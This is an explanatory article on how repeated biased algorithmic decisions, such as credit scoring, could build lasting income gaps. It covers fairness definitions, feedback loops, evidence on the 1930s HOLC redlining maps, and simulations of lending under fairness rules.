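# Algorithmic unfairness and long-run inequality: how repeated biased decisions could shape income and opportunity over decades

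## How one biased decision could become a lasting gap

Banks, employers, courts, police forces and advertisers use algorithms to sort people. An algorithm here is a formula or computer program that uses what an organisation knows about a person to make a prediction, such as how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or a defendant is to miss a court date. The prediction is usually a score, and someone then acts on it, often by accepting everyone above a cut-off. Algorithmic unfairness means systematic and unjustified differences in how such a system treats groups, such as racial groups or women and men. Researchers disagree about which differences are unjustified, and their definitions conflict.

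Most studies of algorithmic unfairness check a system once, against fixed data, and leave out how its decisions affect people afterwards. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls this static fairness. It is harder to tell whether biased decisions build up over the years into lasting gaps in income, wealth and opportunity, or fade. No study has yet followed an algorithm's decisions through to people's incomes decades later, but researchers have evidence about parts of the five-step process that leads from an algorithm's score to a person's income.

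### The chain

Take a reliable borrower who applies for a loan.

1. **A biased score.** The lender's score puts the applicant's chance of repaying too low.
2. **A decision.** The lender turns the applicant down.
3. **A change in prospects.** Without the loan the applicant puts off a training course and earns less than they otherwise would.
4. **New data or behaviour.** The applicant has no repaid loan on file, and may stop applying.
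5. **The next decision.** A few years later a lender scores a weaker file, and the chain starts again.

This kind of chain is a feedback loop, a process in which a decision changes the people or the data that later decisions are based on.

Any link between a biased decision and a lasting gap can fail. A rejected applicant may borrow from another lender or get the money from family. Approval doesn't always help, either. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that a loan can pay for training that leads to a raise, or it can become a burdensome debt. A researcher who finds bias in a credit score has therefore measured only the first link, not the effect on anyone's earnings.

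### Three definitions of fairness

Three criteria come up often, and one invented example illustrates them all. A lender scores each applicant high or low and lends to the high scorers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| High score, accepted | 50 | 20 |
| … of whom repay | 40 | 16 |
| Low score, rejected | 50 | 80 |
| … of whom would have repaid | 10 | 16 |

Calibration means that people with the same score have the same rate of the predicted outcome, whatever their group. The lender's score is calibrated because, in both groups, 80% of high scorers repay and 20% of low scorers would have repaid. If 18 of group B's 20 high scorers had repaid, the score would not have been calibrated, because it would have understated how likely they were to repay.

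Demographic parity requires a lender to accept each group at the same rate, or P(accepted | group A) = P(accepted | group B). Here the rates are 50% and 20%, so the lender fails. Equal opportunity requires the lender to accept applicants who would repay at the same rate in each group, or P(accepted | would repay, group A) = P(accepted | would repay, group B). In group A, 40 of the 50 applicants who would repay get a loan (80%), compared with 16 of 32 in group B (50%). The lender therefore fails this rule too, even though its score is perfectly calibrated.

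Accepting more low scorers from group B at random cannot equalize both the groups' acceptance rates and the shares of their good borrowers who get loans. Suppose the lender accepts 30 more applicants this way. The acceptance rates are now equal, but only about 6 of the 30 will repay, and the share of group B's good borrowers with a loan rises to 69%, still short of 80%. To reach 80%, the lender would have to accept about 48 low scorers, which would raise group B's acceptance rate to 68%, well above group A's.

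The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the field to a conflict between two tests of fairness. In 2016 the news site ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. But among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white ones. Computer scientists then proved that an imperfect score cannot pass both tests when the groups reoffend at different rates.

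*Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) gives a short version of the proof. It sorts each group into a two-by-two grid, with accepted and rejected as the columns and success and failure as the rows. If accepted people succeed equally often in both groups, and rejected people do too, the ratio of the two cells within each column is the same for both groups. Equal error rates make the ratios within each row the same too. Since each grid's four shares add up to 100%, the two grids must be identical unless the score makes no mistakes. Identical grids mean the groups had the same success rate from the start.

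### Outcomes that nobody sees

The arithmetic above depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which no lender knows. Selective labels are outcomes that a decision-maker sees only for the people it accepted, so the data never show which rejections were mistakes. The lender in the table knows that 40 borrowers in one group and 16 in the other repaid, but not that it turned away 26 applicants who would have repaid. Courts have the same problem, since they cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. The missing outcomes also affect later checks of the algorithms. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants misstate both accuracy and fairness for the full pool of applicants.

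A lender can't detect an equal-opportunity gap by testing only its own books. The test compares the share of good borrowers in each group who got a loan, and everyone in the books got one, so the shares are 40 out of 40 and 16 out of 16. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the equal-opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero, whatever the true gap may be.

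The lender could fill in the missing data by predicting which rejected applicants would have repaid. Each group's measured repayment rate would then be off by its rejection rate times the average mistake in those predictions, so the same average mistake distorts the rate more in the group with more rejections. If the predictions are 5 points too low for rejected people in both groups, the lender in the table will understate repayment by 2.5 points in group A (50% rejected) and by 4 points in group B (80% rejected). This adds a false difference of 1.5 points in group A's favor.

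Retraining on such data can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the model accepts only people who turn out to succeed. The new data therefore contain only successes, and retraining on them pushes the model to the most extreme setting available. One remedy is exploration, which means accepting some people with uncertain prospects to learn about them. Exploration costs a lender money, and in other settings it raises an ethical problem. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a bail decision made by coin flip.

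### Five kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the feedback loops they describe by what the decision changes.

In an individual loop, the decision changes the person. A borrower who gets a loan and uses it well becomes better able to repay the next one. In a feature loop, the decision changes the person's record, whether or not the person has changed. A credit score, for example, rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default. In an outcome loop, the decision directly affects the outcome being predicted. A lender that judges an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

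The other two kinds of feedback loop affect who appears in the data. In a sampling loop, people respond to past decisions by staying away, as when students from a group with low admission rates stop applying to a college. In a model loop, the decision determines which cases are used to retrain the model. Employers learn only about the skills of people they hired, and lenders only about repayment by people who got loans. These selective labels create a model loop once someone retrains the system on them. Lending can involve all five kinds of loop at the same time.

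A feedback loop doesn't always make bias worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends a video to 1,000 users from two groups, one of them less interested in the video on average. With a sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and the less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. With an individual loop, the recommendations pushed the two groups' interests further apart. With a feature loop, the system began by underrating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error disappeared as accurate new clicks came in. With a model loop, the errors shrank for both groups, but far more slowly for the less interested one. These are toy simulations about videos, so the sizes of their effects don't carry over to other settings. They do show that a feedback loop can increase or reduce bias, and that a good deal depends on whether the new data are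 accurate.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

How large a gap can repeated bias produce? Let g(t) be the income gap between two groups in year t, as a percentage of income. Let b be the amount that biased decisions add each year. Persistence, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the share of a gap that survives from one period to the next. Then

g(t+1) = ρ × g(t) + b.

A fixed point is a level at which a process stays once it is there. Setting g(t+1) equal to g(t) and solving gives

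g* = b / (1 − ρ).

Subtracting g* from both sides of the first equation shows that the gap's distance from g* each year is ρ times its distance the year before. When ρ is between 0 and 1, this distance shrinks and the gap moves towards g*, so g* is called an attracting fixed point. Once the bias stops, b is zero and the gap itself falls to ρ times its previous size each year.

With a bias of 1% of income a year and no gap at the start, the results are as follows.

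| ρ | Gap after 10 years | Gap settles at | Years to lose half the gap once bias stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 10% | 6.6 |
| 0.98 | 9.1% | 50% | 34 |
| 1 | 10% | never settles | never |

The yearly bias is the same in every row, so much of the dispute over whether unfairness "compounds" is about ρ. Those who expect bias to fade assume that people recover most of what they lost within a few years, through another lender or another job, while those who expect it to pile up assume that they do not. A gap compounds as interest does only when ρ is above 1. At 1.05, it would reach 66% after thirty years and still be growing faster each year.

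The table also shows why a short study could miss whether a gap will level off. After ten years, the gaps for 0.98 and 1 differ by less than one percentage point, which most data sets could not detect, even though only the gap for 0.98 eventually levels off.

Feedback can affect both ρ and b in the formula. Individual and feature loops raise ρ by carrying last year's disadvantage into this year. A model loop keeps b from shrinking to zero, because the lender never collects the data that would correct its mistake. Feedback in the bias can also act like higher persistence. If lenders treat a lower income as a higher risk, the yearly bias grows with the gap and becomes b + c × g(t), which has the same effect as raising persistence to ρ + c. With ρ at 0.9 and c at only 0.05, the gap settles at 20% instead of 10%.

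The formula simplifies by holding b and ρ constant and applying the same loss to every member of a group. It is also linear, so for any ρ above 1 the gap grows forever, which no real gap can do. Pagan and colleagues note that saturation can stabilize a loop that would otherwise grow without limit. A lender, for example, cannot reject more than all of a group's applicants. Nonlinear versions of the model can have several fixed points, which matters most for gaps between generations. A yearly ρ of 0.9 leaves only 7% of a gap after 25 years, whereas a yearly ρ of 0.98 leaves 60%, so a yearly figure is comparable with a parent-to-child figure only after conversion to the same period.

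### Unfairness and welfare

The gap g is a gap in income, but the three fairness criteria concern scores and decisions, not income. Kasy argues that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing and should measure welfare, meaning how well off people are over their lives.

The argument assumes an employer who hires anyone whose expected contribution to profit exceeds the wage. Two common definitions of fairness depend on merit, which here means what a candidate would earn for the employer. Equal opportunity compares candidates of equal merit, and the other definition requires that the people hired from each group turn out equally productive. An employer who could see merit perfectly and hired exactly the profitable candidates would satisfy both. Kasy also proves that the closer profits come to that ideal, the smaller any violation can be. On this reading, the common definitions measure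 departures from profit maximisation and take differences in merit as given, including those that past injustice produced.

Kasy makes an exception for demographic parity, which does not refer to merit. But if one group starts out worse off and a job helps everyone by the same amount, equal hiring rates leave the original difference in welfare in place. Kasy would have researchers estimate how each person would fare if accepted and if rejected, and then compare the whole distribution of welfare under different algorithms, both within and between groups.

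A hiring example in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) shows how much the two approaches can differ. In a version with illustrative numbers, an employer breaks even on a worker with a 50% chance of being productive. It knows only that 80% of one group and 60% of another are productive, so it hires everybody. This policy counts as unfair because the people hired from the two groups differ in average productivity. If the employer then gets a test that perfectly identifies productive workers, it hires only them. The policy now counts as fair because that difference is gone, but 20% of the first group and 40% of the second are out of work.

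Kasy and Abebe also made this comparison with the COMPAS data, estimating jail time under three sets of scores. Under the actual scores, the average difference in jail time between black and white defendants was about 23 days. It fell to about 12 days when they lowered black defendants' scores by one point and raised white defendants' by one. Under hypothetical scores that predicted reoffending perfectly, and so fully met the fairness test, the difference was still about 23 days, but the spread among all defendants (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) rose from 25 days to 60. The estimates depend on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics. They concern only the third link of the chain, measured in days of jail, and do not cover earnings.

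Kasy's result is weaker in practice because it assumes an ideal employer who sees merit perfectly, and real employers do not. The lender in the first table may well be earning as much as its information allows, yet it grants loans to 80% of good borrowers in one group and 50% in the other. When prediction is poor, equal opportunity constrains a profit-seeking lender and reduces its profit.

Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, take a more favorable view of the overlap between profit and fairness. They define a decision as biased if the last people accepted from each group differ in productivity, and they argue that firms have a profit motive to remove such bias without any regulator. They concede, however, that perfectly accurate predictions can be self-fulfilling, so a score that is unbiased by their definition could still lead to a lasting gap. A decision-maker's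 gains are also a poor guide to how applicants are faring. In the lending model of Valdrighi and colleagues, a lender's losses include the cost of turning away good borrowers. Those losses can fall because borrowers have become less creditworthy, since a rejected applicant whose finances collapse no longer counts as a mistaken rejection.

The main reply to Kasy is that equal treatment matters in itself. A woman has a complaint if a lender rejects her because it scores her lower than a man with a similar file, even if she gets a better loan the next day and loses nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two defences of this view. Some philosophers hold that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it, which favours calibration. Others hold that a decision-maker owes each group equal care, and they look at who bears the mistakes. Both appeal to the principle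 of treating like cases alike, so that principle alone is not enough to decide between them.

The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same policy. Kasy describes a university that sets a lower cut-off for minority applicants, and a white applicant who misses a place as a result. Under Kasy's approach, the policy is better if it raises the welfare of people who are worse off. Under the like-cases principle, the rejected applicant may still have a grievance that no total gain in welfare can cancel. Kasy does include bias as one mechanism that could make welfare unequal, and regards how much it contributes as an empirical question.

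## The redlining maps of the 1930s

Between 1935 and 1940, a US federal agency drew maps that graded city neighbourhoods by the risk of lending there. People made these grades without a computer, but the maps are one of the few rating systems old enough for researchers to have followed their effects over a lifetime. Census and tax records cover the seventy years that followed.

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) was an agency set up in 1933 to rescue struggling mortgage borrowers. It bought more than a million troubled mortgages and gave the borrowers easier terms. When that work was nearly done, it surveyed 239 cities and graded their residential neighbourhoods.

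| Grade | Colour | What the grade meant |
|---|---|---|
| A | Green | New, well planned and in demand |
| B | Blue | Fully built and still good, but no longer the first choice |
| C | Yellow | Ageing, with poorer or minority residents moving in |
| D | Red | The changes under way in C areas had already happened |

Redlining means denying people credit because of who lives in their neighbourhood. Many people trace the word to the red areas on these maps.

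HOLC staff worked with local estate agents and lenders. They considered the age and condition of the housing, transport, parks and residents' incomes, and also race and ethnicity. On one form, they wrote that a D-graded part of Tacoma, Washington, "might be classed as a 'low yellow' area if not for the presence" of Black and poorer immigrant families. In the 1930 census, 85% of Black residents of the mapped neighbourhoods lived in areas that later got a D, compared with 33% of white residents.

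Like a credit score, a grade reduced many facts to one ranking of risk, by much the same method everywhere, but it applied to everyone in an area, whatever their own finances. Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, tested how consistent the method was. They divided the mapped cities into hexagons about the size of a city block and trained a machine-learning model to predict each grade from 1930 census data. The model was right for 91% of the hexagons held back from training. That figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, since the test hexagons came from the same cities as the training ones and often lay beside them. Still, the grades clearly followed a pattern that a computer could learn.

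### Two sides of a boundary

Neighbourhoods that were already struggling got worse grades, so simply comparing C and D areas would exaggerate the grades' effect. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) instead compared quarter-mile-wide strips on either side of HOLC boundaries, using maps of 149 cities and censuses from 1910 to 2010. People in neighbouring strips could reach the same jobs, shops and transport. But in 1930, before the maps existed, the Black share of residents was already about 6 percentage points higher on the D side than on the C side, and the gap had been growing since 1910.

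To allow for this, they laid a half-mile grid over each city and picked out lines that the HOLC could have used as boundaries but did not. They gave the most weight to lines whose two sides had differed in the same way before the maps. The effect of the lower grade in year t is then

effect(t) = [real gap(t) − real gap(1930)] − [comparison gap(t) − comparison gap(1930)].

The results for the Black share of residents, in percentage points, are as follows.

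| Year | Gap at real D–C boundaries | Gap at comparison lines | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 6.2 | 5.3 | – |
| 1940 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 1970 | 11.3 | −0.7 | 11.1 |
| 1990 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 2010 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

By 1970 the gap at HOLC boundaries had grown by 5.1 points, while the comparison gap had shrunk by 6.0. More than half of the estimated effect therefore comes from the shrinking of the comparison gap. This could be a weakness, because some of the comparison gaps may have been chance differences that would have shrunk anyway.

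A second method avoids the problem by using only real boundaries that the HOLC had little apparent reason to draw. Mapmakers sometimes ran a line along a convenient street just to close off a shape, so the people on either side were similar. At these boundaries the gap was 0.7 points in 1930, 9.1 in 1970 and 1.6 in 2010, close to the first set of estimates.

Home ownership was 3 to 4 percentage points lower on the D side until 1980, and 1 to 2 points lower from 1990. The gap in house values grew from about 16% in 1930 to roughly 25% in 1980, then fell to under 3% by 2010. At the comparison lines, both gaps closed within a few decades.

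Housing gaps were larger and lasted longer at the boundaries between B and C areas, although almost no Black people lived on either side in 1930. In 2010, home ownership was still about 7 percentage points lower on the C side, or 3.5 points by the second method. Aaronson and colleagues suggest that lenders may already have been avoiding D areas, which would explain why the maps affected C areas more, but they reach no firm conclusion.

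They think the damage began with reduced access to credit. When fewer people can get a mortgage, demand for houses falls, and so do prices. Once a house is worth less than it would cost to rebuild, its owner has little reason to maintain it, and the area declines further. Some families who couldn't get mortgages bought on contract instead, which meant they got the title only with the last payment and could lose everything they had paid if they missed one.

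The maps were one of several causes. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that between 1950 and 1980 the maps accounted for 15 to 30% of the differences between whole C and D neighbourhoods in the Black share of the population and home ownership, and for 40% of the difference in house values. For the period after 1980, they estimate between 0 and 20%.

### The children of 1940

A neighbourhood can decline while the people who grew up there move away and do well. *The Long-run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children* (Aaronson, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) therefore follows people instead of places. It links 4.6 million children aged 16 and under in the 1940 census to their tax returns from 1974 and 1979, when they were about 34 to 55. For schooling, it uses a smaller sample from the 2000 census. It applies the same two boundary methods.

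Children from the lower-graded side got about 0.2 fewer years of schooling. Averaged over both methods and both kinds of boundary, their wages and salaries were 2.9% lower in mid-career, and their income including investments and businesses was 4.3% lower. The size of the loss is uncertain, and the four estimates for the broader income measure range from $1,440 to $5,890 a year in 2000 dollars. Nearly all of these children had left their original neighbourhood by the 1970s, so moving away did not remove the disadvantage.

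Less schooling probably explains only part of the lost income. For it to explain all of the loss, each year of school would have had to raise pay by about 14%, but other research from the period puts the return nearer 8%. Falling house prices may also have left parents with less to spend on their children. The estimated losses were larger for homeowners' children, which fits this explanation, but the difference could be due to chance.

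This study links a neighborhood's rating to children's adult income more than three decades later. It has no data on the steps in between, such as which parents applied for a loan and which ones lenders rejected. Most of the children were white, because few Black families lived near these boundaries in 1940. The estimates for other children were too imprecise to show whether they lost more income. The study is therefore good evidence that a low grade could reduce a child's later income, but it provides little evidence of how much the maps widened the income gap between Black and white Americans.

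### Did the maps cause it?

The economic historian Price Fishback and several co-authors argue that researchers have put too much weight on the HOLC's maps. They contend that the maps mostly recorded disadvantage that already existed, and that another federal agency did its own redlining.

*The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023), which covers nine of the ten largest US cities, found that Black areas graded D were worse off than white areas graded D. If mapmakers had marked down sound neighbourhoods because Black families lived there, the Black areas should have been better off. The study also looked for places where a boundary seemed to bend to take in Black households, and estimated how the maps would have looked without those bends. Racial bias in drawing the maps could explain at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas. Most of these households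 lived deep inside districts that met the HOLC's criteria for a D anyway.

This result concerns whether the grades were biased, given the conditions in the neighbourhoods. Fishback and colleagues attribute those conditions to decades of discrimination in work, schooling and housing. The result also leaves open whether the grades did harm, since even an accurate grade can drive lenders away and so make the area riskier.

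Congress set up the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) in 1934. The FHA insured mortgages, which protected lenders if borrowers defaulted, and by 1949 it was insuring the mortgages on a third of newly built homes. Its underwriting manual, the rulebook for deciding which loans to insure, listed the arrival of "undesirable racial or nationality groups" among the things that lowered a neighbourhood's rating. The FHA also had its own maps. The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023) describes FHA maps of two Wisconsin cities that use the same four colours as the HOLC's and are dated 1934, a year before the HOLC began its survey.

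In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022) studied FHA activity in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. The FHA was already avoiding the neighbourhoods later coloured red before the HOLC maps existed, and its pattern of activity changed little afterwards. The HOLC, by contrast, lent widely in those neighbourhoods. In 1940 Black households held 4.5% of its mortgages, compared with 2.6% of those from all other lenders. The HOLC had made most of its loans before it drew the maps, which it officially kept confidential.

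Aaronson and colleagues reply that the maps did not stay entirely secret. Local lenders helped make them, and the FHA received copies, possibly as early as 1937. In the three cities, the FHA insured very few mortgages in D areas before 1937 and almost none afterwards, so the maps may have had a modest influence. They also argue that HOLC boundaries can stand in for the FHA's. In Chicago, 82% of people lived in areas with the same grade on both maps. If the FHA's maps caused the damage, a study of HOLC boundaries would understate the total effect of federal redlining.

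That reply no longer attributes the whole effect to the HOLC. But which agency's rating lenders used matters little to whether a biased rating can have lasting effects. The more serious possibility is that the ratings had no effect and the mapmakers simply foresaw which streets would decline.

### Mapped and unmapped cities

A rule about city size helps test this. The HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, and researchers know of no FHA practice that changed at the same threshold. Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities just above it with 26 unmapped cities just below. In 1930 home ownership was 48% in the mapped cities and 46% in the others. By 1980 it was 55% and 58%, so it had risen 5 percentage points less in the mapped cities. Skilful forecasting by the mapmakers can't explain the difference, because they made no forecasts for the unmapped cities.

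Hynsjö and Perdoni provide newer estimates from the same threshold. They used a model to estimate which grades the HOLC would have given neighbourhoods in unmapped cities. This let them compare, for example, a D area in Phoenix with an area in Raleigh that would probably have received a D. By 1940 a D grade had lowered house values by about 8% and raised the Black share of residents by 1.3 percentage points. The fall in house values came from historically Black neighbourhoods, where it was about 13%. Immigrant neighbourhoods with the same grade had no measurable loss.

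In these cities, the effect on house values lasted until about 1980 and was undetectable from the mid-1980s. D areas as a whole had no clear long-run loss of home ownership, but in low-income D areas the home ownership rate was still 5.6 percentage points lower in 2010 than in similar unmapped areas. These estimates are more conservative than those from the boundary study, but they come only from cities with fewer than 60,000 people in 1930. Neither study can show how the biggest cities would have developed without the maps.

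### What carries over to an algorithm

The case is most useful as evidence of how long the effects of biased decisions can last. The HOLC had finished its maps by 1940, and Congress banned racial discrimination in home lending in 1968. Yet in the boundary study, the effect on segregation peaked around 1970 and the gap in house values around 1980. Researchers would have missed these peaks if their data ended in 1950, and would have found little effect if it began in 2010.

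The effect on segregation fell from 11.1 points in 1970 to 1.9 in 2010. If the bias stopped in 1970, this decline implies a yearly persistence of about 0.96 in the accumulation formula, with half the remaining effect disappearing every 16 years. The figure is rough, partly because the 2010 estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. True persistence was lower if lenders kept discriminating after 1970, and higher if new laws narrowed the gap. A 1977 law pressed banks to lend in poorer areas, for instance, but Aaronson and colleagues cannot show that it caused the recovery. Another possible cause is that developers found the run-down buildings in D areas cheap to replace.

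The HOLC drew its maps once and did not use later defaults or house prices to revise the grades, so we can't learn from this case what happens when an algorithm retrains automatically on new data. The feedback occurred in the neighbourhoods themselves, where scarce credit led to disrepair and lower prices. The FHA came closer to retraining because it kept updating its maps, but few of them survive.

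## Simulated lending: do fairness rules help in the long run?

Unlike the HOLC, which graded each neighbourhood once, a modern lender scores people repeatedly. Researchers have no data from lenders that tried different fairness rules over many rounds, so they simulate the lending. They specify how a lender decides and how borrowers respond, then calculate the changes in simulated credit scores or wealth. The results depend heavily on the assumed responses.

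Requiring lenders to meet demographic parity or equal opportunity would usually lead them to accept more people from the group they now reject more often. Whether that helps the group depends on how the extra loans affect the people who get them.

### The outcome curve

The later studies build on the model in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). A lender ranks applicants by credit score and accepts everyone above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. Borrowers who repay gain points on their score, and those who default lose a larger number. Rejected applicants' scores stay the same on average. The score is calibrated, and p is the chance that an applicant with a given score would repay.

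With a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default, a borrower's expected score change is

75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) = 225p − 150.

This is positive when p is above two-thirds. If the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, its expected profit is 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above three-quarters. Borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying would therefore gain on average from a loan that the lender does not want to make.

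A hypothetical group B has 100 applicants in five score bands of 20. The lender starts with the top band and works down.

| Chance of repaying | Expected score change per borrower | Lender's profit per loan | Share of group accepted so far | Average score change, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.6 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.2 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.0 | 60% | +4.5 |
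| 40% | −60.0 | −1.4 | 80% | −7.5 |
| 30% | −82.5 | −1.8 | 100% | −24.0 |

Plotting the last column against the acceptance rate gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. Its slope at any point is the expected score change of the next person accepted. Each new borrower is riskier than the one before, so the slope keeps falling and the curve has a single peak. Here it peaks at an acceptance rate of 40% and crosses zero at 67.5%. The group's average score improves below that second rate and declines above it.

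A lender that cares only about profit accepts the top 20% of group B, which raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. The average rises by more than this if the lender accepts between 20% and 44% of the group. Between 44% and 67.5%, it still rises, but by less than it would have without a fairness rule. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm, and they call a fall in the average score active harm.

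They also prove that a profit-seeking lender never causes active harm in this model. The proof assumes that the lender requires a higher chance of repayment than the borrower needs to benefit on average, as it does here (three-quarters against two-thirds). That is plausible for a bank that loses the whole loan in a default and earns only interest otherwise. It would not hold for a lender that profits from loans that leave borrowers worse off.

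### How the same rule can help or harm

The next example adds a better-off group A, whose five bands have repayment chances of 90%, 90%, 80%, 80% and 50%. Without a fairness rule, the lender accepts 80% of group A. With one, it picks the most profitable pair of cut-offs that complies. The table shows what happens to group B.

| Lender's rule | Group B is 10% of applicants | Group B is 50% of applicants |
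|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20% accepted, +10.5 | 20% accepted, +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% accepted, +4.5 | 40% accepted, +12.0 |
| Demographic parity | 80% accepted, −7.5 | 40% accepted, +12.0 |

The two columns differ only in the sizes of the groups, not in anyone's finances. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 100 of them in group B and the rest in group A, and the lender is considering raising its acceptance rate from 60% to 80% for both groups. It would make 20 more loans in group B, losing 1.4 on each, and 180 more in group A, earning 0.2 on each. The lender would gain 8 overall, so it raises the rate, and the 20 new borrowers in group B lose 60 points each on average. When the groups are the same size, bad loans to group B cost the lender too much, so it stops at 40%, which happens to be the best rate for group B.

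Equal opportunity is a milder rule in this example because it compares acceptance rates only among people who would repay. When the lender accepts 60% of group B, it reaches three-quarters of the people in that group who would repay, and it can match that share in group A by accepting about 68% of the group. But Liu and colleagues show that neither rule is better in every case.

Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the worse-off group. Suppose that of every 100 people in group B, 30 have a 90% chance of repaying and 70 have a 10% chance. A profit-seeking lender accepts the 30 and so reaches 27 of the 34 who would repay, or 79%. Of every 100 people in group A, 60 have an 80% chance and 40 have a 70% chance. The lender accepts the 60 and reaches 48 of the 76 who would repay, or 63%. By the rule's measure, group A is now the disadvantaged group. If group A is nine times as large as group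 B, the most profitable way to comply is to reject some of group B's best applicants, which lowers group B's acceptance rate from 30% to about 24%.

All this assumes that the lender's scores are right. If they are too low for group B, the lender already lends the group too little, so a fairness rule can increase lending by more before it leads to over-lending. Liu and colleagues conclude that the case for such rules is stronger where scores are biased in this way.

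They also suggest dropping the comparison between groups and choosing the cut-off that raises the worse-off group's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. In the first example, that means accepting 40% of group B. The lender's profit on the group falls from 12 to 8, and the group's average gain rises from 10.5 points to 12. But the lender must know how loans change people's scores.

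### Real scores, assumed responses

Liu and colleagues then ran the model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850. The data showed how scores were distributed among Black and white Americans, and what share of each group at each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed the 75-point gain and 150-point loss rather than taking them from the data. They also assumed that the lender lost either 4 or 10 times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan.

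With the smaller loss, demographic parity led to over-lending and lowered Black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity and profit-seeking raised it by similar amounts. With the larger loss, no policy lowered the average score. A lender that loses more on each default is more cautious with everyone, so even when it accepts each group at the same rate, that rate is too low to reduce the average score.

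The simulation therefore measures only how a loan changes a person's credit record. It does not include income, and a lower credit score is an imperfect sign that a borrower is worse off, since someone who defaults may still have used the money to finish a training course.

It also covers only one round of lending. In the invented example, when the lender accepts 80% of group B, 50 people repay and gain 75 points each, while 30 default and lose 150 each, so the group's average score falls. When the lender accepts 20%, 18 people gain and 2 lose. The 50 who repay under the 80% policy may qualify for cheaper credit next time, and the 30 who default may be refused credit for years. An average over one round can't show which effect is larger in the long run. Liu and colleagues deliberately limited the model to one round because they expected changes in the wider economy to overwhelm the effect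 of the lender's choices over longer periods.

### From one round to many

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) report in *Simulating Eutopia* that D'Amour and colleagues simulated repeated lending in 2020, using two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. One-step analysis failed to predict the long-run results. In the simulation, a lender that followed equal opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group over time, while a profit-seeking lender did not.

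In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) worked out mathematically when such reversals happen. In their model, each person is either qualified (able to repay, for instance) or not, and the lender sees only an imperfect signal of this, such as a score. After each decision, people can become qualified or unqualified, at rates that depend on whether the lender accepted them.

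Let s(t) be the share of a group that is qualified in round t. Let k be the share of qualified people who stay qualified, and m the share of unqualified people who become qualified. Then

s(t+1) = k × s(t) + m × (1 − s(t)),

and the fixed point is

s* = m / (1 − k + m).

Persistence in this model is k − m. Both k and m depend on how many people the lender accepts, so a fairness rule can move the fixed point by changing that number.

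Acceptance could give people resources or encouragement that make them more likely to be qualified later, which Zhang and colleagues call a "leg-up" effect. It could also lead people to make less effort, a "lack of motivation" effect. The next table uses invented rates for both effects. The lender at first accepts 50% of a group's qualified people and 20% of its unqualified people. A fairness rule then raises those rates to 80% and 50%.

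| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified people who become qualified | 30% if accepted, 10% if rejected | 10% if accepted, 30% if rejected |
| Qualified people who stay qualified | 90% if accepted, 70% if rejected | 70% if accepted, 90% if rejected |
| Long-run share qualified without the rule | 41% | 57% |
| Long-run share qualified with the rule | 59% | 43% |

The same rule raises the qualified share by 18 points in one case and lowers it by about 13 in the other. For simplicity, the example holds acceptance rates constant. In the full model, the lender resets its cut-offs every round as the groups change.

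Zhang and colleagues prove three results for cases where the full model has only one fixed point. The first concerns two groups whose scores reflect qualification equally well but who respond differently to decisions. Demographic parity and equal opportunity then narrow the long-run gap if the leg-up effect dominates and widen it if lack of motivation dominates, though in special cases the gap stays the same. The group that was behind stays behind whichever effect dominates.

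In another case, both groups respond to decisions in the same way, but unqualified members of one group tend to get lower scores. If acceptance helps people qualify later and good loans are profitable enough, equal opportunity always narrows the gap, while demographic parity may narrow it or put the other group behind. If two groups would have ended up equal without any rule, but their scores reflect qualification differently, imposing either rule makes them unequal.

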